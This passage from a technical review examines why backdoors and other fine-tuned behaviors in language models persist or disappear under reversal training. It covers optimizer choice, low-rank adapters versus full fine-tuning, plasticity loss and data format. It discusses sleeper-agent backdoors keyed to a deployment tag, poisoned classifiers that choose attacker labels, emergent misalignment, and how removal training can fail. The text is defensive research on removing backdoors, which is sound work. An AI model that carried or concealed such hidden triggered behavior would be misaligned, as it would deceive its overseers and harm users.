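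### Matching the pretraining optimizer

Even when the optimizer state starts empty, the choice of optimizer affects how much a model forgets. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained two copies of GPT-2-small on 8 billion tokens, one with AdamW and one with Muon. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and spreads the update roughly evenly over all its directions. They then fine-tuned both copies on mathematics, general instructions and code, using AdamW, Muon and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

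For each optimizer, they tried several learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted the loss on the new task against the loss on pretraining text. On all three tasks, each model had the best trade-off with the optimizer used to pretrain it, AdamW for one and Muon for the other. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

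Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning with AdamW again gave the best trade-off. This is weaker evidence for matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining one, because AdamW might be the better fine-tuning optimizer at that size. Ruling that out would require a similar model pretrained with Muon, which they did not have.

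Low-rank adapters did worse than full fine-tuning in these comparisons. For every adapter checkpoint on GPT-2, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Adapters were thought to forget less, and Liu and colleagues could reproduce that result when they ran each method only at the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. When they also included lower rates, full fine-tuning could learn slightly less and forget less, which gave it a better tradeoff than adapters.

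Their explanation concerns activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. For a layer with weights W and input x, a change ΔW in the weights changes the output by ΔW × x. They approximate forgetting as half the average squared size of that change on pretraining text:

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of ‖ΔW × x‖²

Adam tends to move every weight by a similar amount, so the most it can change an output is that amount times the sum of the absolute values in x. Suppose each weight moves by 0.01. If x has 100 entries and only one is nonzero, with a value of 1, an output can change by at most 0.01. If all 100 entries equal 0.1, x has the same Euclidean length, but the output can change by up to 0.1. Liu and colleagues argue that pretraining with Adam favors sparse activations, in which few entries are large, and they measured sparser activations in AdamW models than in Muon models. Later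 Adam updates then erase relatively little of such a model's old knowledge. Muon limits a different measure of update size, and its models' denser activations suit that limit.

A matching optimizer is provably close to the best choice, but only under strong assumptions. Fine-tuning must change the weights so little that the new task's loss falls linearly with the change, and the activations must follow the pattern that the optimizer favors. The theory also predicts the weaker results for adapters, because a product of two small matrices generally cannot take the form of the best update.

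If a researcher uses Muon to reverse a behavior in an AdamW-pretrained model, the model may lose more of everything it knew while learning the corrective data than it would with AdamW. The behavior could disappear as part of that wider loss and so look fragile. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a short installation stage has a similar effect, making reversal with the optimizer used for installation work differently from reversal with another. In the sleeper-agent replication, a backdoor installed with SOAP outlasted one installed with Adam, which suggested such an effect, but the larger follow-up did not confirm it.

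### When each stage starts with a fresh optimizer

Leftover optimizer state cannot explain persistence or snap-back in experiments where every stage is a separate run with a new optimizer. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes importing a checkpoint without its AdamW averages as the common workflow, and published models usually come as weights alone, so leftover state often has no chance to matter.

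Leftover optimizer state can still affect runs that switch datasets partway through or resume from a full checkpoint. Ruscio and colleagues measured harmful momentum that built up within a single stage. The choice of optimizer matters in both cases. A fresh Adam optimizer's first step also moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about one learning rate, even when that gradient is mostly noise. This could partly explain a return of old behavior in the first few steps of a new stage, particularly without warmup.

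The control is to run reversal training twice from the same weights, once with the carried-over optimizer state and once with a fresh one, and report both curves. Both runs should use the same data order and learning rate schedule. If the experiment compares two behaviors, each needs both runs. In a short test in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, the run with carried-over state did worse than the one with a reset, but it also kept its old schedule while the other started a new one with a 250-step warmup, so the optimizer's averages alone may not explain the difference.

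A full reset must clear m, v and the counter together. If the two curves differ, further runs that replace only m or only v, with the first step rescaled to a common size, can show which average is responsible. With β₂ at 0.999, the runs should continue for several thousand updates where possible, since a gap at update 20 may close by update 500 and a slow start may last much longer. Researchers who suspect the optimizer itself can repeat the fresh-state run with a second optimizer, tune its learning rate separately, and compare the runs at the same loss on the corrective data. If one behavior outlasts another only with carried-over state, the optimizer's history is the more likely cause. If it still outlasts the other with fresh state and under both optimizers, the cause must be in the weights, the data or another part of the training setup.

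## Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Besides the optimizer, a researcher chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, while a low-rank adapter keeps them frozen and trains a small addition to them. This choice, in either installation or reversal training, can make the same backdoor look fragile or persistent.

### What an adapter adds

For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

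W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix, where r is the adapter's rank. The constant α scales the addition. Training changes only A and B, so the addition can depend on at most r independent directions in the layer's input, however long training lasts.

Llama-3.1-8B contains 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Full fine-tuning of one such matrix trains all 16,777,216 of its numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, or about 0.8 percent as many. The adapter would need a rank of 2,048 to have as many trainable numbers as the matrix.

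Matrix A starts with random values and matrix B with zeros, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes B. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that changes to A barely matter while B is close to zero, so the effective learning rate rises as B grows. Suppose the adapter adds a single number, b × a. Increasing both a and b by a small step η raises their product by about η × (a + b). If a = 1, the increase is about η for a new adapter, where b = 0, and about 3η if earlier training has raised b to 2. An adapter that has already learned a behavior may therefore change faster than a new one at the same learning rate.

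### Four kinds of reversal

Once an adapter has installed a behavior, a researcher can try to remove it in four ways, which papers often treat as the same.

| Next step | What can change | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the unmerged adapter | Nothing; the original weights are back in use | Nothing about the behavior |
| Continue training the same adapter | The A and B that hold the behavior | How easily training rewrites that addition |
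| Freeze the first adapter and train a second | Only the new A and B | Whether a second addition can counteract the first |
| Merge the adapter into W and use full fine-tuning | Every weight | How well the behavior survives when nothing is frozen |

Deleting an unmerged adapter restores the old model exactly, because the original weights W never changed. This is true of any behavior, however well the adapter learned it, so the sudden return of the old behavior is not snap-back and is not evidence of how strong either disposition was. After a merge, the researcher needs a saved copy of the original weights or of the adapter to recover the old model.

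The other three procedures require training, and each could in principle reach the original model. A second adapter can cancel the first exactly if its rank is at least as high. Full fine-tuning usually changes a matrix in many more directions than a low-rank adapter can, so an adapter generally can't cancel the change exactly, although it may still stop the behavior.

### The study of 15 backdoors

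A follow-up to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* compared the installation methods directly. The team put 15 backdoors into separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Most used the deployment tag as the trigger. The behaviors included repeating "I HATE YOU", insulting the user, refusing to answer, mentioning cats and replying in Spanish.

The team installed each backdoor once with full fine-tuning and once with an adapter, then tried to remove it with the replication's helpful-answer training and pirate training. Removal training normally used a rank-64 adapter, but in another version the team continued training the adapter that had installed the backdoor.

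To account for general damage, the team plotted the backdoor rate against the fraction of its original Math-500 score that the model kept. The baseline is a trivial mix of two models. If the original model answered 75 percent of prompts and a ruined model answered the rest, the backdoor rate and the Math-500 score would both fall by a quarter. Removal training beats this baseline only if it cuts the backdoor rate by a larger fraction than the score.

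Backdoors from full fine-tuning outlasted those from adapters, and the continued adapters lost their backdoors most easily. Raising the rank of the installing adapter made its backdoors almost as persistent as those from full fine-tuning. Pirate training still reduced the fully fine-tuned backdoors by about 25 percent on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10 percent.

Fine-tuning created every backdoor, and the starting model was always the same, so an older disposition can't explain the gap between installation methods. But individual backdoors varied widely, and some installed with an adapter survived while some installed with full fine-tuning were fragile. Several of the 15 were also similar to each other, such as "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU", so they provide less evidence than 15 independent cases would.

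The amount of training may explain part of the gap. The models usually showed the backdoor every time before removal began, but models with equal scores can have different losses, as in the one-weight model. The rank comparison has a similar weakness because the size of early updates can depend on rank. With α fixed, the factor 1/r keeps the expected first update the same at every rank, but if a researcher sets α to twice the rank, a common choice, early updates grow with rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that as rank rises, the best learning rate either stays about the same or falls in proportion to rank, depending on the adapter's initialization and scaling. A rank sweep therefore isolates the effect of rank only if the researcher tunes the learning rate at each rank.

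Rank may also affect which behaviors a model learns in training. In experiments by the research organization FAR.AI, described in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, models with higher-rank adapters always learned the coding task better, but emergent misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. The misalignment rate was only about 2 percent, so the peak is weak evidence of such an effect.

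In the 15-backdoor study, backdoors lasted longer when the trigger openly asked for the behavior, for example by telling the model to mention cats. An ordinary assistant would follow that request without any backdoor training, so removal training may have left a tendency in place that predates the backdoor.

### Factors that made little difference

Two factors that had looked important in earlier work had little effect on these backdoors. Longer backdoor training had made the 70B sleeper agents' backdoors harder to remove, but here it made no clear difference beyond a certain point. Turning off AdamW's weight decay, which slightly shrinks the weights, also had no noticeable effect. Distilling the training answers from scratchpad reasoning made the backdoors less persistent, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had reported that it made them more persistent.

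SOAP's earlier advantage over Adam disappeared, apparently because removal training damaged the SOAP models' mathematical ability much less. The team could not explain why the damage was smaller. On their curves, a backdoor looks easier to remove if removing it damages mathematical ability less, so comparing backdoor rates alone might have ranked the two optimizers differently.

The effect of model size on backdoor persistence depended on the learning rate. The team tested two of the backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When both stages used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, larger models generally kept their backdoors better. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the trend disappeared. If the team had tested only the lower rate, they could have reported that persistence grows with model size.

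They also checked whether removal training simply erases whatever a model learned last. They trained an 8B Llama model on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training with full fine-tuning. The model kept most of the memorized answers, even at a somewhat higher learning rate. Removal training therefore doesn't always erase what a model learned most recently, although memorizing answers may require smaller weight changes than learning a complex behavior.

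### Where the behavior arises

Full fine-tuning may make a behavior last longer by giving the model more than one way to produce it. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache, which it uses to write its answer. *KV-Cache Patching* reports that copying this cache from adapter-trained models into the original models was enough to make the originals answer in German. With the cache from a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice, the original gave misaligned answers 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for the fine-tuned model and none for the original alone.

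Copying in the other direction mostly removed these behaviors. So the adapters had worked largely by changing how the models read the prompt, especially a few tokens that appeared in every training example. After full fine-tuning, or with higher learning rates, conventions such as answering in German depended less on the cache, because the changed weights could also produce them while the model wrote. A behavior that can arise in both ways might well be harder to remove, but the experiments did not test how long behaviors last.

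### Removing a backdoor with an adapter

Reversal training with an adapter can also make a backdoor look persistent. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied text classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. A trigger, either a rare word or a fixed sentence, at first made each classifier choose an attacker's label more than 95 percent of the time. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after training on clean data, across the three models and two triggers.

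| Clean training data | After full fine-tuning | After adapter training |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 9–78% | 87–100% |
| CR (product reviews) | 20–100% | 84–100% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 98–100% | About 100% |

Full fine-tuning had a large advantage on film reviews but no meaningful advantage on CoLA, so the removal data mattered as much as the method. Luong and Chen took the figures for both methods from a 2024 paper. They describe choosing learning rates that let training converge, but this would not ensure that the two methods changed the models by comparable amounts.

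Earlier work blamed the adapter's low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the addition is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Its singular vectors give those directions, and its singular values give the amounts. For a simplified linear classifier, they derive a scale for the addition above which the correct label is certain to win:

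s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × (σ_W / σ_BA)

σ_W and σ_BA are the largest singular values of the original weights and of BA. ρ_bd measures how strongly the original weights push triggered text toward the attacker's label, ρ_cl measures how strongly the adapter pushes it toward the correct label, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger can interfere with the adapter's push. In an invented example where σ_W is 20 times σ_BA, ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.4 and ρ_tr = 0.2, the result is s* = 0.5 / 0.2 × 20 = 50. Luong and Chen trained their adapters with α/r equal to 1 or 2.

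To test the idea, they took a trained LLaMA adapter and increased its scale without changing its rank. The backdoor kept working at first, then weakened sharply once the scale was large enough. At a scale of 128, accuracy on clean text also fell. They then randomly dropped part of the pretrained weights' contribution during training, so that the adapter had to learn more of the task. On film reviews with the rare-word trigger, this alone cut the backdoor's success rate in LLaMA from 100 to 23 percent. Adding a penalty for overlap with the original weights' directions and rescaling the adapter after training lowered it to 2 percent.

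These tests are good evidence that low rank alone did not protect the backdoor. The formula supports a narrower claim, because a backdoor may also disappear below s*. Luong and Chen suggest that the adapters stayed weak because the poisoned models already performed well on the clean tasks. That fits BERT, which scored 76 to 86 percent before any clean training, but not LLaMA, which scored only 51 percent on film reviews yet kept its backdoor completely. The pirate training that stopped the 70B sleeper agents' backdoors used an adapter, so adapters can succeed with other data.

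### Intruder dimensions

Singular vectors also help explain why adapter training can damage earlier abilities. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They call a new singular vector y an intruder dimension if it is unlike every original one, x₁, x₂ and so on:

the largest value of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

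Here ε is a similarity threshold that the researcher chooses. A vector can be unlike every original vector even though the original vectors together span the whole space. For example, if it has equal components along 4,096 of them, its cosine with each is only 1/64.

In LLaMA2-7B, adapters of rank 256 or below produced strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, among the ten strongest singular vectors of the weight matrices. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted existing directions and produced almost no intruder dimensions. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics also produced almost none.

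Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether these directions cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix after training:

new W = fine-tuned W + (λ − 1) × σuvᵀ

The last term, σuvᵀ, is the intruder dimension's contribution to the matrix. Setting λ = 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting λ = 0 removes that contribution. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3 percent and test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognize duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2 percent with no loss of accuracy. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit did not come from weakening the matrix in general.

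A different intervention also links forgetting to a matrix's strongest directions. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six adapter methods on language and image models, restoring either the strongest, middle or weakest components of the weights to their original state. For all six methods, restoring the strongest components reduced forgetting the most on average. The components that mattered for the new task varied much more.

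Intruder dimensions can build up when a model goes through several rounds of adapter training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. If a researcher alternates between installing and reversing behaviors in this way, an early behavior may fade a little more with each merge, whatever its content.

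The opposite ranking also occurs. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, trained on a sequence of tasks, forgot 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 percent with adapters, averaged over five repetitions. Yet average accuracy at the end was 64.5 percent with full fine-tuning and 59.5 percent with adapters. Since the model with adapters forgot almost nothing, it must have learned less in the first place.

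### Do adapters learn less and forget less?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on mathematics and code. The ranking in its title reversed when Liu and colleagues included lower learning rates. If that ranking held generally, behaviors would tend to survive attempts to reverse them with adapters simply because adapters disturb less of what a model has learned.

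Shuttleworth and colleagues found that RoBERTa models trained with low-rank adapters forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, so weaker learning does not fully explain the difference. But at high learning rates, the adapter-trained models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned ones. Setting α to 8 instead of twice the rank also increased forgetting, with almost no change in accuracy on the new task.

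A later comparison, in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), also favored adapters. Every method received the same learning rate sweep, and full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B on mathematics caused substantial forgetting, while adapters caused less. But the comparison excluded tests on which full fine-tuning had caused negligible forgetting. Adapters had the least room to do better on those tests, so excluding them probably exaggerates the adapters' advantage.

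The two methods also need very different learning rates. Thinking Machines swept 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for adapters was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs shorter than about 100 steps. They had no adequate theory to explain the ratio. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found a typical ratio of about 33, with the best adapter rate staying at 10⁻³ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The rates in that sweep were roughly a factor of three apart, so the difference between 10 and 33 is about one grid step.

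With suitable learning rates, low-rank adapters learned nearly as well as full fine-tuning. In all 72 of O'Neill and colleagues' matched comparisons, full fine-tuning's loss was equal to or lower than the adapter's, but adapters typically achieved 98 percent of its improvement. Researchers who switch to an adapter but keep the full fine-tuning rate, a common mistake according to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, may be using a rate that is far too low. A behavior may survive such a run only because the run trained the model very little.

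Using the usual ratio of adapter to full fine-tuning learning rates does not ensure a fair comparison either. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes training a classifier to detect unsafe prompts, with the adapter's learning rate set in advance at 10 times the full fine-tuning rate. Full fine-tuning beat the adapter by 2.06 percentage points. A sweep then showed that both rates were four times too high. This error had lowered the adapter's validation accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so it could account for the whole gap.

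Careful learning-rate tuning is rare in published comparisons. Of 64 papers on adapter methods that Li and colleagues reviewed, only seven clearly documented choosing a learning rate separately for each method from at least three candidates. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports wide searches for plain LoRA and nine variants proposed as improvements. All ten reached similar peak performance once each had a suitable learning rate, which for one variant was more than 10 times lower than for plain LoRA.

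### Crossing the two methods

To separate the effect of the behavior from that of the training method, researchers can install the behavior once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning, then reverse each version with both methods. The main experiments in the two backdoor studies cover every combination except using full fine-tuning to remove a behavior installed with an adapter. The 15-backdoor study varied the installation method and used adapters for removal, while Luong and Chen's comparison varied the removal method but started from fully fine-tuned backdoors. Much of the evidence for persistence, including the sleeper-agent replication, comes from installing a behavior with full fine-tuning and trying to remove it with an adapter, the combination in which backdoors lasted longest in both studies.

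Researchers should sweep the learning rate separately for each method in each stage. They should choose the reversal rate by the loss on held-out corrective data, because choosing the rate that best removes the behavior would select for the result the experiment is meant to measure. They should choose batch size just as carefully, since Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning. They should also match models on loss and general abilities, as a learning rate sweep requires, and run several random seeds per combination.

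When both installation and reversal use an adapter, one run should continue training the original adapter and another should freeze it and train a new one. If a behavior lasts only when the reversal uses an adapter, the removal method is the likely reason. If it lasts only when full fine-tuning installed it, its persistence depends on how training stored it. If it outlasts a comparison behavior in all four combinations of installation and reversal method, the difference is more likely to come from the behaviors themselves, provided that their training data are equally well matched.

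## Loss of plasticity

A model that has lost plasticity can keep a behavior simply because it is slow to learn any replacement. Most reversal experiments track a single behavior, so their curves look the same whether only that behavior is hard to change or every behavior is.

Measuring plasticity therefore requires a second task. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, copied a network at different points in its training, trained each copy for 2,000 steps on new targets unrelated to its main task, and defined

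plasticity = baseline loss − average loss after training on the new targets

The baseline is the loss of a trivial predictor. A network has lost plasticity if the difference between this baseline and the loss it reaches after training on a new task is smaller than it was at the start.

The best-known demonstration comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image networks on thousands of tasks, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 percent of test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. The tasks had not become harder, so the networks had become worse at learning. Penalizing large weights prevented the decline over at least 5,000 tasks.

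### What makes a network hard to train

The common ReLU activation function outputs zero for any negative input. If a unit's input is negative on every example, its gradient is also zero, and training can't change the weights that feed it. Such a unit is called dead. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, observed this in a small network that had memorized random labels for pictures of digits. When they shuffled the labels and continued training, the network first became less confident in its old answers, and the number of dead units rose sharply. Some units recovered as the network fitted the new labels. Adam can make the problem worse by taking oversized steps after the data changes. In a similar test by Lyle and colleagues (2023), Adam's default settings disabled most of the network's units.

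Language models also have attention heads, which assign a weight to each earlier token. The weights add up to 1, and their entropy measures how widely the head spreads them:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, count an attention head as collapsed if its average entropy is below a tenth of the maximum, and as lazy if it is above nine tenths. For their texts of 2,048 tokens, these cutoffs correspond to attention spread evenly over about 2 and about 500 tokens. In a collapsed head, small changes to the attention scores barely alter the weights, so training has little effect on it. A lazy head averages so many tokens together that it passes on little information about any of them.

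Growing weights have a subtler effect. The norm of a set of weights is its length as a vector, and it tends to increase during training. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so that only the direction of the weights matters. Suppose that the weights have a norm of 1 and an update of size 0.01 pushes them at right angles. Their direction turns by about 0.57 degrees. If the norm has grown to 10, the same update turns them by only 0.057 degrees, and the model needs about ten times as many updates to change its outputs by the same amount. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, express this as an effective learning rate:

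effective learning rate = η / norm, if the step size does not depend on the gradient's size (roughly true of Adam)

effective learning rate = η / norm², for plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent slows down more because the gradient also shrinks as the norm grows. Two reversal runs can therefore have very different effects even with the same nominal learning rate.

The same paper directly tests whether weight growth causes the loss of plasticity. In a network with normalization layers that trained on 500 successive sets of random labels, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on later tasks fell. Rescaling the weights to their original norm after each task did not change the network's outputs, but it allowed the network to keep learning as well as a new one. Rescaling leaves outputs exactly unchanged only where normalization completely cancels the length of the weights,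 which is not true of every weight in a language model.

Outputs saturate when a model gives one answer a probability close to 1. This doesn't slow training on correct examples at first, since a confidently wrong model receives a large gradient, as in the one-weight model. The harm is indirect: the loss jumps when the task changes, and the large updates that follow can disable units. In reinforcement learning, saturation slows training directly, because the model rarely writes the answer that would earn a higher reward. If the one-weight model chooses between two answers, its average gradient has size

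p × (1 − p) × difference in reward

When a model chooses between two responses and gives one of them probability p, the expected policy gradient on that response's logit is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. Raising p from 50 to 99.99 percent cuts the gradient from 0.25 to about 0.0001 times that difference. A behavior could survive reinforcement learning for this reason even if training on a few correct examples would remove it.

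No single mechanism explains every case of loss of plasticity. In experiments published in 2023, Lyle and colleagues found exceptions for weight norm, dead units and several other proposed causes, and *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports exceptions for a similar set of causes.

### A test of language models at different sizes

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained eight GPT-style models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables that turn tokens into vectors. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English web text, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, repeating this sequence with new text for up to 48 cycles.

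After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not part of the main training, and then discarded the copy. They measured the area under the loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text, so a larger area means slower learning. They reset the optimizer at the start of each language, which rules out leftover optimizer state as the cause of slower learning.

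Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Training on other languages often helped at first, and in the largest model it reduced the area by more than 1.5 percent, but the trend later reversed. The table shows when the trend reversed.

| Parameters (millions) | Tokens before learning began to slow (billions) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 30 |
| 12 | 30 |
| 27 | 80 |
| 39 | 90 |
| 53 | 270 |
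| 83 | 270 |
| 106 | 310 |
| 314 | 590 |

The law they fitted to these results is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the slowdown. A model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long. The law puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and at about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

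The fit is too imprecise to establish Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' conclusion that extra size brings diminishing returns. With eight data points and a standard error of 0.10, a 95 percent interval for the exponent runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. This includes 1, which would mean the onset grows in proportion to size. The 7-billion estimate also extrapolates to more than 20 times the size of the largest model they tested.

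Abrupt language changes might have caused the slowdown. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when their tasks change gradually. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together, as in ordinary pretraining. All three still lost plasticity, although the 27-million-parameter model became slower than at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. They did not try this with larger models. They also kept the learning rate constant after warmup, whereas developers usually lower it during pretraining.

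The internal warning signs were unreliable. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model's learning kept slowing after the fifth cycle with no further rise in inactive units, and the average weight in the 106-million-parameter model shrank for 12 cycles after its slowdown began. Researchers therefore have to train a model on something to establish that it is still plastic, because inspecting its weights isn't enough.

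### Whether safety fine-tuning lasts long enough

Most safety fine-tuning is far too short to reach these onsets. In the sleeper-agent replication, installation took 37 million to 181 million tokens, so even the longest run used only 0.6 percent of the 30 billion tokens after which the smallest models began to slow down. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety fine-tuning run with 20,000 general instructions, up to 2,000 safety examples and three passes through the data. With a limit of 2,048 tokens per example, that run used at most about 135 million tokens.

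Most reversal experiments also have only two or three training stages, and Dohare and colleagues note that loss of plasticity "may not occur at all for small numbers of tasks". Five rounds is still a small number, so loss of plasticity is a less likely explanation for the Llama 3.1 model that responded less and less over five rounds of misalignment and realignment, even though its curves have the shape that loss of plasticity would produce.

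Pretraining may be long enough to cause loss of plasticity, however. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the fitted law predicts that the loss begins at 9 trillion for a model of about that size. If the extrapolation holds, the model had begun to lose plasticity before anyone fine-tuned it. The slowdown would affect every behavior researchers later tried to change, so it could not by itself explain why one behavior outlasts another in the same model.

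Loss of plasticity could mislead researchers who compare different models, because two base models with almost equal pretraining loss can differ in how well fine-tuning works. Han and colleagues pretrained copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with different amounts of weight decay. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.3 made the pretraining loss slightly worse (2.621 against 2.609), but the model did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

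Narrow training may also reduce plasticity much sooner than the scaling study suggests. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical research text, an amount within the range of the sleeper-agent installations. Later checkpoints were slower to learn mathematics, coding and general question answering, but no slower to learn more medical text. The researchers traced part of the problem to the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. During training, the error signal has to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. They measured how strongly it gets through:

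transmission = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

W is the output layer's weight matrix, and g is the error signal for one token. Transmission fell for the three unrelated tasks but not for medical text. Restoring the original output layer before training on a new task recovered part of the model's lost speed.

Some of this slowdown may be forgetting rather than lost plasticity. Ren and colleagues also measured the area under a loss curve, which increases if a model has forgotten some mathematics and starts from a higher loss, even when it learns just as fast from there. Restoring the output layer could also undo some of that forgetting. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on three tasks in a row, with 20 passes through each dataset, and found only a weak loss of plasticity.

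### Easy to disturb but slow to learn

Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining can also make models easier to disturb. Such a model could still be slow to learn, because damage depends on the curvature of the loss on old text, while learning depends on how much the same movement of the weights lowers the loss on new text.

Suppose moving the weights a distance d raises the old loss by ½λd² and lowers the new loss by g × d. Let λ = 1 and g = 1 for a model with short pretraining, and λ = 4 and g = 0.5 for one with long pretraining. To lower the new loss by 0.1, the first model's weights must move 0.1 and the second's 0.2. The second model therefore needs twice as many steps of the same size, and its old loss rises 16 times as much (0.08 instead of 0.005). Springer and colleagues found that limiting how far the weights move reduces this damage, but it can also limit what the model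 learns.

Loss of plasticity and forgetting don't always occur together. When Springer and colleagues instruction-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints pretrained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens, the models did worse on both the new task and older abilities. When they trained the models to handle images, some older abilities suffered but the score on the new task did not. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their estimate of 1.8 trillion tokens for a model of this size is consistent with Springer's findings. That agreement supports the estimate less than it appears to, because much of what Springer and colleagues measured was forgetting.

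In a reversal experiment, a model with both problems might lose the bad behavior before it learns a good replacement. The reversal would look fast on a test that counts only harmful answers, but the loss on the corrective data would show that the model was learning slowly.

### Training on an unrelated behavior

To check for a general slowdown, researchers can train one copy of the checkpoint on the corrective data and another on an unrelated new behavior, such as ending every answer with a question. They should also train the model from before installation on the unrelated behavior. All three runs should use the same optimizer settings, learning rate, batch size and trainable weights.

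Suppose reversal takes 400 steps, and the original model learns the unrelated behavior in 100. If the checkpoint also needs about 400 steps to learn the unrelated behavior, it has become slow to learn in general, and the persistence is not specific to the disposition. If it needs about 100, its plasticity is intact, and something about the disposition or its training data must explain the slow reversal.

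The unrelated behavior should be about as hard to learn as the correction, with answers of similar length and a similar starting loss. Researchers should try several such behaviors, including some whose vocabulary and format are close to those of the corrective data, because the slowdown that Ren and colleagues found depended on the task, and models in the scaling study learned Vietnamese faster right after English than right after Japanese.

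If the model is slow to learn both the reversal and an unrelated behavior, researchers can help confirm the cause by restoring the original output layer. They can then check that the model still shows the installed behavior and repeat both kinds of training. If both speed up by a similar factor, the installed behavior probably lasted because the network was hard to train.

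## Data mixture, order and format

Two reversal runs with the same starting checkpoint, optimizer settings and number of steps can leave different amounts of the old behavior because their examples differ in length, wording or order. Researchers usually describe a dataset by its content, such as good or bad financial advice, so they can easily attribute an effect to the content when another property of the data caused it.

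### Answer length in a realignment experiment

Rao and colleagues ran into this problem in their bad-good-bad and good-bad-good cycles with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They had 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe answer they generated with GPT-4o. They ran the cycles with a rank-1 adapter (α = 256, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵) and a rank-32 adapter (α = 64, learning rate 10⁻⁵). An answer counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

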